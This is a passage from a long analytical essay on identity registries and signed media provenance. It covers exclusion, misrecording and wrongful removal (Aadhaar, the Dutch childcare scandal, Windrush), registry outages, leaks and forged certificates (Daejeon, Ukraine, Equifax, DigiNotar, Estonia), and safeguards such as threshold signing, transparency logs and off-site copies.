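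The use of SAVE, a service for checking immigration status, has changed in a way that critics would recognise from the history of passports. It began in the 1980s as a check on people applying for public benefits. In 2025 officials connected it to Social Security records, which also cover citizens, and let states submit long lists of voters. Texas announced in October 2025 that it had checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 as possible non-citizens. At one minute per voter, checking them by hand would have taken 300,000 hours, or about a year's work for 170 people.

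Supporters of linking databases can reasonably answer that governments should check eligibility, and that separate databases protect privacy but also help people cheat. Estonia's agencies also exchange data, but each query needs permission and leaves a record that the resident can often see. Linking records for one stated purpose, with a log, carries much less risk than a general instruction to remove barriers to data sharing, because the person affected has a chance to find out and object.

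China has gone further by offering a central identity service for use across the internet. Its rules for a national online identity number took effect on 15 July 2025. A person applies through a government app with an identity card, a face scan and a phone number, and receives a digital certificate and a string of letters and digits that does not reveal their name. When the person signs up to a participating platform, the platform checks with the service that the credential is valid. It normally may not also demand the person's name and identity number.

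This can protect people from companies. Chinese law already required platforms to verify their users, so many businesses held identity numbers that they could leak or sell. Under the new system, a business may hold only the code. But the police ministry's service can connect the code to the person and see which platforms request a check. Like online Aadhaar checks, the system is centralized in all three senses. The unlinkable credentials described earlier would also have hidden from the issuer which platforms a person visits.

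Using the number is officially voluntary. State media reported in May 2025, before the rules took effect, that about 6 million people had obtained one during trials. Critics doubt that it will remain voluntary if most platforms adopt it. In a 2024 post, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the proposal to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour. The post soon disappeared from Chinese social media. Critics fear even more that officials could one day cancel a person's number and shut them out of many platforms at once.

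That fear has some basis in how Chinese officials used an earlier system. During the pandemic, people had to show a green health code on their phones to travel or enter buildings. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 rural bank customers red, although they posed no known health risk. The banks had frozen their deposits, and some customers had travelled to the city to protest. Changing a record was enough to stop them from moving around the city. The government punished five officials after a public outcry.

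Somebody who films a protest and posts the video from a verified account effectively identifies themselves to the police. Other viewers usually see only a username, so the verification doesn't help them tell whether the video is genuine.

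## Who is left out or wrongly recorded

The officials in Zhengzhou singled out the people they wanted to stop, but most people whom registries fail were not singled out. Some never enrol, and others enrol but the check does not recognise them. An entry can also describe a person wrongly, and officials can cancel a correct entry. The same four failures can affect recordings, so a viewer who relies on registries will doubt some genuine footage.

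### Never enrolled

According to the latest global count, in UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024), governments have registered 77% of children under five, up from 75% in 2019, which leaves about 150 million unregistered. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 90 million of them. Coverage there is 51%, ranging from 88% in southern Africa to 41% in eastern and middle Africa. More than 50 million other children are registered but have no birth certificate, so their families may be unable to prove the registration.

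Families face long journeys to the registration office, repeat visits and fees, and many don't know how the process works. Even free registration can cost a labourer two days' wages if the office requires two visits. In some places officials discriminate by sex, ethnicity or religion.

Over 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The figure was just over a billion in 2017. More than half of these people are children whose births nobody registered. In 12 developing economies, men are more likely than women to hold an identity document, and the gap reaches 20 percentage points in Niger.

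About 41% of adults without an identity document say they cannot buy a SIM card. A witness in that position may struggle to send a video, let alone prove who filmed it. The World Bank also counts 2.9 billion people without a digital identity they can use for online transactions. If viewers expected every recording to come with an official credential, more than a third of the world's people could not yet provide one.

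### Enrolled but not recognised

In Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, poor households buy heavily subsidised grain each month from licensed shops. In 2016 the state began requiring many shops to check customers' fingerprints against the Aadhaar database. Officials wanted to stop shopkeepers from selling rations on the open market while recording them as collected.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the change, covering 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery chose 87 sub-districts to get the scanners first, while the other 45 kept the old system, so the researchers could compare what households in each group received.

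The scanners alone did not reduce the diversion of grain. A fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much grain they took home. The average household received about as much as before, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

The savings came in 2017, when the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced deliveries accordingly. Corruption fell, but households also received less, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing stock had less to hand out. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

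The economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected on the website Ideas for India that summaries of the study implied an experiment had proved that fingerprint checks cut corruption. Their objection is fair, because the evidence for savings comes from comparing the periods before and after the state changed its deliveries, not from the lottery, which tested the scanners.

Overall failure rates also don't show who is affected. Suppose scanners wrongly reject 2% of genuine customers each month. If the failures were random, about one household in five would fail at least once in a year, and nearly all of them would succeed the next month. If the same households failed every time, because hard manual work had worn down their fingerprints or their village had no signal, 2% would get nothing all year. A government that published only the monthly rate could not tell the two cases apart.

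### Recorded wrongly

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance for part of the cost of childcare. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the cost, according to NL Times (2020). It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed money it had already paid. A parent who had underpaid by a few hundred euros could therefore owe €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

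Parents were also more likely to come under suspicion if they had a second nationality. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny for this reason. Municipal registers had stopped recording the second nationality of Dutch citizens in January 2014, but the data protection authority found that the tax office's systems still held copies of this information for 1.4 million people in May 2018.

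The tax authority also kept a list of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Most did not know they were on it, so they could not dispute their entries. An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024) concluded that all three branches of government had failed to see that they were treating citizens unjustly.

This scandal arose because officials wrongly labelled parents as fraudsters, not because the population register recorded false names or addresses. Most of the facts about the parents were probably right. A system that verified identity perfectly would still have sent them the demands for repayment.

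### Removed, or never given papers

Jharkhand cancelled many ration cards between 2016 and 2018 on the grounds that they belonged to "ghost" households that did not exist. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that a team of economists found close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. Many of these households had only failed to link an Aadhaar number, and officials took the missing record as evidence that they did not exist.

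The Dominican Republic removed people who had been in its records since birth. Juliana Deguis Pierre was born there in 1984 to Haitian parents, and a registrar recorded her birth. When she applied for an identity card in 2008, the electoral board, which runs the civil registry, refused her. The constitution had long given nationality to everyone born in the country except groups such as the children of diplomats and of foreigners "in transit". An old regulation had limited transit to ten days. On 23 September 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that foreigners without legal residence also counted as in transit, however long they had lived there. It ordered the board to examine birth records back to 1929.

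A 2012 survey had counted about 210,000 people born in the country to Haitian immigrants, though the ruling did not affect all of them. After protests abroad, Congress passed a law in May 2014 that restored the nationality of people whose births the state had registered, honouring entries it had at first rejected. People it had never registered had to sign up as foreigners and could apply for naturalisation two years later. Fewer than 9,000 signed up before the deadline.

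Commonwealth citizens who had settled in Britain before 1973, later known as the Windrush generation, could stay permanently under the Immigration Act 1971, but the Home Office did not give them papers or keep a list of who they were. This did little harm for decades because few people asked them for proof of their right to stay. Then laws of 2014 and 2016 made landlords and banks check immigration status, and strengthened existing checks by employers.

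Paulette Wilson arrived in Britain from Jamaica in 1968, aged ten. Officials decided she was in the country illegally, stopped her benefits and detained her in 2017, although government records showed 34 years of her national insurance contributions. In 2010, the Home Office had destroyed old cards recording some migrants' arrival. It said the cards were not reliable evidence of continued residence, which was true, but they could have shown that somebody had arrived before 1973. A later Home Office review identified 164 people it had detained or removed who might have had the right to stay.

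### Whether better registration is the answer

Defenders of registries can reply that most of these people needed more registration. Wilson would have been safe with an official document, and the Dominican law treated people with a birth entry far better than those without one. Coverage can also rise quickly. In India, the share of children with registered births rose from 41% in 2005–06 to 80% in 2015–16, according to Child in the City's *One quarter of the world’s children are ‘invisible’*.

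Registration has also improved outside India. The number of unregistered children under five in Asia and the Pacific fell from 135 million in 2012 to 51 million in 2024, according to Scoop's *New UN Report Notes Major Gains In Civil Registration*, though falling birth rates probably explain some of the drop. Botswana has reached universal registration, and Côte d'Ivoire has passed 90%. UNICEF attributes progress mainly to abolishing fees, opening more offices, digitising the process and registering children through health services and schools.

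This answer is strong for people who have never enrolled but weaker for the others. Households in Jharkhand lost their rations even though India was enrolling people very successfully. Higher coverage can even make the remaining errors more harmful. When half the population has no papers, clinics and shops have to find other ways to deal with people. Once nearly everyone has papers, staff may refuse anyone who doesn't, as other Windrush migrants discovered when landlords and employers began to ask for documents.

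### Recordings without a record

The same errors affect recordings as follows.

| Failure | A person | A recording |
|---|---|---|
| Never enrolled | A child whose birth nobody registered | An old film, or footage from a phone that cannot sign |
| Not recognised | A labourer whose worn fingerprints do not match | A signed clip that a messaging service has compressed |
| Recorded wrongly | A parent listed as a fraudster | A real photograph labelled as AI because the phone sharpened it |
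| Removed | A citizen whose papers officials have cancelled | A genuine picture from a camera whose maker has lost its certificate |

Unsigned footage is by far the largest group. WITNESS (2025), the human rights group, expects a significant part of online content never to carry verifiable provenance. It warns that viewers could believe one journalist's picture and doubt another's because only one of them had the right tools. C2PA concedes much of this in its own assessment of possible harms. Signing software may not run in pirated programs, and some developers may support only newer devices. Before version 2.0, the standard let a tool sign on behalf of a person or organisation without being on any trust list. C2PA accepts that ending this may raise barriers for small media outlets and individuals.

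A witness in a war zone is especially likely to have an old phone or copied software. A platform's moderators may also remove her footage for violence before investigators have saved it. Detection software offers little help. WITNESS (2026) reports that it works badly on noisy, low-resolution clips in languages other than English, and that the organization's staff see false claims of fakery as a dominant threat in the conflicts they document.

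An archivist can sign a film from 1975 today, but the signature shows only that the file has not changed since then and that the archive vouches for it. Proof of when an archive held the file may be better evidence. If a library can show that it held a copy in 2010, that copy did not come from a recent video generator, though somebody could still have staged or edited the scene. Archives could create similar evidence for all their holdings now by publishing a hash of each file with an independent time-stamp. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 10 million files would take only 320 megabytes. Archives have to do this soon for it to be useful, because a forger can claim to have discovered an old film at any time, and each year more of the files that archives receive could be AI-generated.

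Some witnesses could sign their recordings but should not, because the signature can expose them. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, sets out seven scenarios in which provenance records expose people. In one that Masnick quotes, an organisation documenting war crimes leaves its name off footage from a dangerous region, but the footage still carries the signature of the software that made it. The organisation uses the same unusual software for videos that it publishes under its own name elsewhere, so a hostile government can search for the signature and find the match. The match points to the organisation because few other people in the region use the program and the organisation is known to work there.

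A photographer in such danger could still show that she works for a news agency without revealing who she is. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) gives this example and describes methods that range from a pseudonym to full anonymity. The photographer can then rely on the agency's reputation, but a resident who belongs to no organisation cannot do the same.

WITNESS points out that a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their recordings can carry verified credentials, without changing the C2PA standard. Officials could then shut out a critical journalist, much as they could deny a dissident a personhood credential, and people abroad might never learn why her videos lacked credentials.

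### What courts should make of a missing signature

Lawyers disagree about how much a missing record should count. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, want courts to rely on technical evidence that they can measure. They score a file on its signed record, its watermark and a cryptographic proof that an authorised AI model produced it. Each score s lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight w. The combined score is

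1 − (1 − w₁s₁)(1 − w₂s₂)(1 − w₃s₃).

The procedure for domestic courts requires a file to have a combined score of at least 10/11, or about 0.91. A genuine video from an ordinary phone has no signed record, no watermark and no proof from an AI model, so all three of its scores are zero, and so is its combined score. The formula doesn't include witness testimony, so the procedure rejects the video however many people saw the event.

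The International Criminal Court has already relied on social media videos in its 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes a procedure for that court under which missing credentials would ordinarily count neither for nor against a recording, particularly if it is older, reposted or from a conflict zone.

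Under Dashti's proposal, the party offering a video first explains where it came from and how it has been kept since. Anyone who calls it a fake must then identify a concrete problem, such as a platform's label that contradicts the stated origin, and not just say that videos can be faked. The judges look more closely only if someone identifies such a problem. They may then order disclosure, hear experts or give the video less weight. A picture that matters little to the case needs less support than a recording that is the only evidence of a criminal order.

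Dashti's approach is better suited to witnesses, but it will get harder to apply as signing spreads. If 90% of genuine clips were signed, an unsigned clip would on average deserve more suspicion, as the earlier calculation showed. Dashti partly allows for this by asking whether credentials should reasonably have existed. A missing signature could therefore count against a ministry's official video but not against a refugee's phone video. Judges would need information about the source that a single technical score cannot provide.

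### Fallbacks, burden of proof and speed

Every large registry makes mistakes, so the harm depends heavily on whether people have a fallback, meaning another way to get the same service when the check fails. Suppose a million households collect monthly rations, 2% fail the fingerprint check and each failure takes three months to correct. Without a fallback, 20,000 households would miss 60,000 rations. If shops could serve 95% of them by checking another document, the losses would fall to 1,000 households and 3,000 rations. But a dishonest shopkeeper could use the fallback to record sales that never happened, so inspectors would need to visit a sample of the households recorded as using it. The visits cost money, but they put the burden of preventing fraud on the state instead of on people who have done nothing wrong.

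A newsroom can still use an unsigned clip by questioning witnesses and comparing the footage with satellite pictures, but it loses this ability if it replaces the staff who do that work with a tool for reading signatures.

When records don't settle a question, the side with the burden of proof loses. Home Office staff often asked Windrush migrants for documents covering every year they had lived in Britain, which few people keep for half a century. The government could have searched its own tax records much more easily. Dutch parents had to answer accusations without knowing the reasons for them. In both cases officials put the burden of proof on the people who had less information.

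Criminal courts cannot do the opposite in every case, because the accused is often the weaker party. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, forbids judges to make the accused disprove the charges. Dashti argues that judges can still require the accused to give a reason for doubting a video, since this is much less than proving the video false. Dashti also thinks judges should not dismiss a defence objection as too vague when the prosecution holds the original file and the defence has not seen it.

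Corrections can come too late or reach the wrong people. The Dutch cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate victims of the benefits scandal. Four years later, two parents who had given evidence to the inquiry were still fighting to get their children back from foster care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The government had earlier required too much proof from parents, but it apparently required too little when it paid compensation. The finance ministry expected to pay several thousand people and paid about 44,000. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 of them were not really victims. At €30,000 or more each, those payments came to at least €600 million.

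British victims also waited for compensation. By September 2021, more than two years after the Windrush scheme opened, about 6% of the people the Home Office expected to be eligible had received any money, and at least 23 had died before they were paid.

How quickly a mistake about a recording needs correcting depends on how the recording is used. If a resident films shelling, her video could warn people in the next street for perhaps an hour, which is too short for any appeal against a false "fake" label. The International Criminal Court can take years to assess the same video, provided somebody has saved the original.

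## What happens when a registry fails

A failure of the registry itself harms everyone who relies on it, often on the same day, whereas a wrong "fake" label on one resident's video harms her and the neighbours she could have warned. The records may become unavailable, so nobody can check anything. They may leak to strangers. Or somebody may find a way to forge entries or credentials, so false claims pass every check.

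Forgery is the worst of these for a society that has stopped inspecting recordings. People notice an outage within minutes, and a leak does not by itself change the result of a check. But no verifier can tell a forged credential from a genuine one, and people who have learned to trust the signature have little reason to look further. If the forger of the Kherson clip could have signed it in the governor's name, residents would have had more reason to believe it than if no registry existed. An impostor who deceives an enrolment office gets one genuine credential, but someone who controls the issuer's signing key can forge any number, in any name.

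### When nobody can consult the records

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire started at South Korea's main government data centre, in Daejeon, while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The Korea Times (2025) reported an initial count of 647 systems offline, 436 of them serving the public, and officials later raised the total to 709. The fire took down the main portal for public services and disrupted post office deliveries and crematorium bookings. It also affected the mobile identity cards people use for internet banking, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025).

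Twenty-one days after the fire, technicians had restored 357 of the 709 systems, including 31 of the 40 graded most important, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. They restored the last three on 29 December, and the government announced full restoration the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to the same newspaper's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

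State auditors blamed the fire on human error, according to 김 (2026), *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, a Korean news report. Workers from unregistered subcontractors had switched off only one of eight battery racks. The centre's managers had refused a fire inspection in 2024, saying the server room was a security zone. During the fire they asked firefighters to hold back on water to protect the equipment. A third of the systems, 237, kept their original data and their backups in the same room. Only 54 had a separate recovery system, and staff managed to use seven of those. The auditors put the damage at 351 billion won, roughly $250 million.

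On 19 December 2024, Ukraine's justice ministry suspended its registers after a cyberattack. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* links the attack to Russian military intelligence and says the ministry manages about 60 state databases. The suspended registers covered births and deaths, inheritance, powers of attorney, property and companies, according to the Bingham Centre's *The Dynamics of the Judiciary in Ukraine* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Ukraine* explains that owners could not sell their homes or let them on long leases without the property register, so most transactions stopped.

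Officials promised to restore the registers within two weeks. Three registers that notaries use came back after 11 days and civil registration after 16, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025). The property register and several others took 32 days, and NV's *Ukrainian state registers resume operations after cyberattack by Russia* (2025) notes that staff were still entering missing data after that. The justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said no data had been lost, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. Ukraine recovered from the attack in about a third of the time South Korea needed after its accident, although Ukraine had far fewer systems to repair.

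The designers of a checking tool must decide what it does when the registry does not respond. Suppose a resident's phone has to consult a government registry before it accepts a video signed by the governor. If the tool rejects everything during an outage, it will reject genuine evacuation orders. If it accepts everything, an attacker can disable the registry and then post a fake. A tool that reports "unable to check" avoids both errors, but the resident then has to inspect the video and check other sources, so people need to keep those skills even where a registry normally works.

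### When the records leak

In 2017 attackers stole records on about 147 million Americans, more than half of the country's adults, from the credit bureau Equifax. Banks and government agencies used the company's files to confirm people's identities. The breach is unusually well documented because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and committees of both houses investigated it.

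Equifax received a warning in March 2017 about a flaw in the software behind its website for disputing credit reports, but it did not fix the site. Attackers got in on 13 May. A device meant to inspect traffic leaving the network was not doing so because a digital certificate it needed had expired months earlier. When staff renewed the certificate in late July, they noticed the intrusion almost at once. By then the attackers had spent 76 days copying names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, addresses and some driving licence numbers.

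The Equifax theft weakened a common method of enrolment, though it did not change anyone's record. Many agencies checked applicants by asking questions that supposedly only the right person could answer, such as the size of a past loan. Anyone with a stolen credit file could answer some of them. In 2019 the GAO reported that the tax agency and Login.gov's operator had stopped relying on such questions, but that the Social Security Administration and others still used them. It is unclear whether the stolen files led to many false enrolments. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and if the purpose was spying, the thieves may have had little interest in opening bank accounts.

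Digital signatures withstand a leak of this kind much better, because a thief who knows everything about a person still does not have that person's secret key. Signatures do not protect the leaked information itself, however, and a person can replace a stolen key but not a date of birth or fingerprints. A country that enrols its people by fingerprint and iris scan can therefore suffer a leak that it cannot repair for as long as those people live.

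### DigiNotar: forged certificates for real websites

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In 2011, web browsers accepted a certificate for almost any site from any authority on their trust lists, so DigiNotar could issue one for Google.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's network in June 2011 and on 10 July created a certificate for Google's websites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 forged certificates, including some in the names of Facebook, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar found the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the forgeries it knew about, but it missed the Google certificate. It did not tell the public or the browser makers about the break-in.

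In August somebody redirected Google connections from people in Iran to an impostor, which presented that forged certificate and could then read their email and passwords. Fox-IT found that computers at about 300,000 internet addresses had checked the Google certificate with DigiNotar's service, and more than 99% of those addresses were in Iran. The service rejected only certificates on a list of cancelled ones, so it accepted a forgery that nobody knew about.

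The discovery depended on a short second list in Google's browser, Chrome, which named the authorities that Google really used. Users of other browsers saw nothing wrong, but an Iranian user's copy of Chrome rejected the certificate. He asked about it on a Google help forum in late August, seven weeks after the intruder had created the certificate.

Cancelling individual certificates could not contain the damage, because the intruder had tampered with the logs and nobody could be sure that the count of 531 fraudulent certificates was complete. Browser makers instead removed DigiNotar from their trust lists, so its genuine certificates stopped working too. Microsoft delayed the change in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, so that Dutch agencies could replace their certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September. Removing a state's only identity issuer is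 much harder, because every citizen would lose their credential at once.

### Estonia: a flaw in the cards

Estonia faced something close to that problem in 2017. Researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found a flaw in software that the chip maker Infineon supplied for creating keys. Estonia's ID cards used RSA, a method in which the secret key comes from two very large prime numbers and the public key contains their product. RSA is safe because nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes from the product. Infineon's software chose primes that followed a pattern, which made them much easier to find.

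The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. The researchers estimated that recovering one secret key of the length the cards used would take a single processor core at most about 140 years, or 1,000 cores 51 days, and would cost between $20,000 and $40,000. Forging everybody's signature would therefore have been too expensive, but an attacker could have afforded to forge the signature of one minister or judge.

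The authorities learned of the flaw at the end of August and announced it on 5 September. They closed the public directory of keys because an attacker needed the victim's public key to attempt an attack. They let people keep using the cards for two more months, including to vote online in local elections. On 3 November, after the researchers had published their method, the government suspended the affected certificates until holders updated their cards, which they could do online or at a service point. The update switched the cards to a different signature method that the chips already supported. Roughly half a million people had updated their cards by the end of March 2018, and officials reported no known misuse.

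Estonia had several advantages that DigiNotar's customers lacked. The researchers warned it privately before publishing, the cards contained a second method, and many Estonians could sign in with a phone identity service that did not use the faulty chip. The government accepted two months of risk to keep the cards in use. That choice turned out well, but it relied on an estimate of the attack's cost, which a better attack could have made wrong.

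### One authority or many

Spreading trust over several authorities may help with these failures, depending on whether each authority can act alone. Suppose each authority has a 2% chance each year that somebody gains control of its signing key, a figure invented to make the comparison easier.

When any of ten authorities can vouch for anyone, a forger needs to compromise only one. If each independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. With a hundred authorities, it rises to 87%.

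Suppose instead that five authorities exist and a credential is valid only if at least three sign it. A forger now has to control three of the five in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three authorities from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the chance is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%,

or about one in 13,000.

This result assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose all five authorities use the same software, and there is also a 0.5% chance each year that a flaw in it exposes every key at once. Requiring three signatures doesn't protect against that flaw, so the total risk rises to about 0.51%.

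| Arrangement | Chance of a forgery in a year |
|---|---|
| One authority | 2% |
| Ten authorities, any of which can vouch for anyone | 18.3% |
| Five authorities, three of which must agree | 0.008% |
| The same five, with a 0.5% risk of a shared flaw | 0.51% |

Shared weaknesses are common. Infineon's faulty software was also in identity cards in Slovakia and Spain and in the security chips of many laptops, so countries that had never worked together had the same problem. A fault in Nikon's software affected every camera of one model. DigiNotar ran several certificate servers, but one administrator's name and password gave access to all of them. South Korea's 709 systems belonged to many agencies, but they went down together because they were in one building.

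Requiring several authorities to agree also affects outages. If each of five authorities were offline 1% of the time, independently, a system that needed all five would be unusable for about 429 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single authority. One that needed any three would be unusable for only about five minutes a year. A threshold somewhat above half therefore protects against both forgery and outages, but it costs more to run, and three officials have to examine each application instead of one. If all three look at the same forged birth certificate, their agreement adds little protection against forgery.

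An easier precaution is to limit what each authority may vouch for. If ten countries each signed credentials only for their own officials, the chance of a forgery somewhere would still be 18.3%, but the chance of somebody impersonating a particular governor would be 2%. Passports already work this way, since a border officer's software accepts the French key only for French passports. C2PA's trust list doesn't limit authorities like this, so it doesn't give Prokudin's office the same protection.

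### What the cryptography findings of 2026 mean for credentials

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could in principle cause a different kind of failure. A forger normally has to steal an issuer's secret key. If the mathematics behind a signature method is weak enough, the forger can calculate the secret key from the public one, which the issuer has to publish. There would be no break-in for the issuer's staff to find, and a new key of the same kind would be no safer.

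Nobody has shown publicly that this is now possible. The joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) does not name the affected methods. It says that the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that NIST does not name the methods either. Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, also thinks that NIST's declaration of confidence in the new standards refers to research Anthropic had already published, not to the private findings.

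Cryptographers have therefore had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) examined which methods the National Security Agency told operators to look for. The list included the shorter elliptic curves, a family of signature and encryption methods, but left out RSA and a longer curve called P-384. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This is a careful but unconfirmed reading of indirect evidence. Soghoian also reports that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advice.

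The inference matters for registries because many digital wallets and mobile licences use 256-bit curves, which phones' secure chips commonly support. If it is right, the most valuable targets are the private keys of issuers and certificate authorities, since anyone who calculated one could forge credentials for a whole country. If the attack is still expensive, as Valsorda thinks the official wording may imply, attackers would probably target those keys first, and ordinary phone owners would be at less risk.

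Issuers can prevent harm from forged signatures by changing methods before an attack becomes practical, because a forgery deceives only verifiers who still accept the old method. Encryption lacks this advantage, since an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. Old documents will still need an independent time-stamp made with a newer method, because a forger who obtained a key could sign a new document and backdate it.

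Changing the signing method takes longer than changing a key. Valsorda notes that a system for verifying identity is safe only when it no longer accepts any vulnerable root. If a country starts signing its ten-year passports with a new method in 2027 and holders renew at a steady rate, 70% of passports will still carry old signatures in 2030, and border software will have to accept them. A forger can then imitate an old passport. Officials could look up old passports in the issuing country's records during the transition, but this would make the checks depend on a central service again.

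Governments are moving faster as a result. In June the White House told federal agencies, in *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), to reduce the quantum risk as far as feasible by the end of 2030. On 3 December NIST urged organisations to speed up their plans, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

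NIST (2025) defines "crypto agility" as the ability to replace a method without interrupting a service. Estonia could repair most of its cards without printing new ones mainly because they had some of this ability in 2017. The country switched to a method that uses the P-384 curve, which Valsorda considers usable only until a post-quantum replacement is available.

### Public logs

Engineers at Google responded to DigiNotar by designing a system called Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each new website certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. A forger who steals an authority's key can still create a certificate, but has to submit it to the logs before Chrome will accept it. The website's owner can find the forged certificate by watching the logs.

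The log's operator must not be able to remove an entry unnoticed. The log therefore combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. Anyone can use about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte of data, to check that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries.

These logs have a good but uneven record, because they expose a forgery only if somebody checks them. In September 2015 Google used them to find a certificate for its own site that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission only days earlier. Further checks found many more test certificates that Symantec should not have issued, and browsers had stopped accepting its certificates by late 2018. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued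 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the company Cloudflare. Fina called them a testing error. They were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025, even though Cloudflare runs such logs.

A similar log would suit a short list of officials. If a government logged every signing certificate it issued for a governor, Prokudin's office and journalists could spot one the office had not asked for. But a log of ordinary people's credentials would show everyone who had enrolled. An issuer could instead publish a salted hash of each credential that only the holder could recognise, but few holders would check. The logs also depend on signatures, and website logs mostly use a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda's inference is right, their receipts may need replacing as well.

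### Checks and services that work without the centre

A credential that a verifier can check offline keeps working when a data centre burns down, but the verifier may not know about a recent revocation. If a shop updates its copy of the revocation list once a week, a thief can use a stolen credential there for up to seven days after it is revoked. Verifiers can set the maximum age of the list according to the risk. A bank opening an account might require a list from the past hour, and a library might accept one from last month. During an outage, the bank would have to wait or use another check, while the library could carry on.

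Staff can also go back to manual methods if they still know how. After the Daejeon fire, immigration officers typed in the addresses that travellers could not enter themselves, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). The country's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month. Hospitals telephoned or faxed their cases to local health centres, which entered them in online forms. For the diseases that the agency later compared, these forms recorded 3,913 cases, about 95% of the 4,098 in the restored system. In Ukraine, notaries had five business days to register what they had done during the outage, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*.

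These substitutes worked for a few weeks and for simple tasks. They would have been less useful for proving identity to a stranger, which requires a document that people already hold. Paper certificates and plastic cards are worth keeping alongside digital ones for this reason. Paper also resists remote attack, since nobody can alter sheets in a thousand town halls from abroad. English parishes began taking a similar precaution in 1598 by sending copies of their registers elsewhere. But paper copies are slow to search and easy to forge one at a time, so a clerk who accepts them during an outage should check them against the database once it is working again.

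### Copies in other places

South Korea is now introducing the separation it lacked. *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) reports that the government has regraded about 15,000 systems by their importance to the public, after discovering that it had ranked some vital ones too low. Systems in the top grade must have a working duplicate in a distant data centre and recover within an hour. The resident register is one of 13 urgent systems due to get recovery facilities by mid-2027, and the government intends to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

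A live duplicate protects a registry against fire but not against forgery, because it copies false entries too. To undo tampering, a registry also needs older copies that nobody can alter, kept for longer than an intruder is likely to go unnoticed. The forged DigiNotar certificate for Google went unnoticed for seven weeks, so a month of old copies would not have been enough for a registry in a similar position.

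Some governments keep copies in other countries. Estonia stores its most important databases in a government data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. It has never had to run the state from there. Ukraine changed its law shortly before the Russian invasion in 2022 so that it could move government data to servers abroad. After the attack of December 2024, a pro-Russian group called XakNet claimed to have deleted the justice ministry's backups in Poland as well as the originals. The minister said that no data were lost, which suggests that the group's claim was false or that other copies existed. An intruder may be able to reach a backup abroad through the ministry's own network, so at least one copy should be offline.

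A copy abroad would let a government in exile go on proving who owned a house or who was a citizen. It would not stop an occupier from reading the copy left behind. To protect people such as the Kherson witness, officials would need a way to destroy the local records in time, which the Dutch resistance had to do with explosives.

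## Whether registries can be limited or abolished once built

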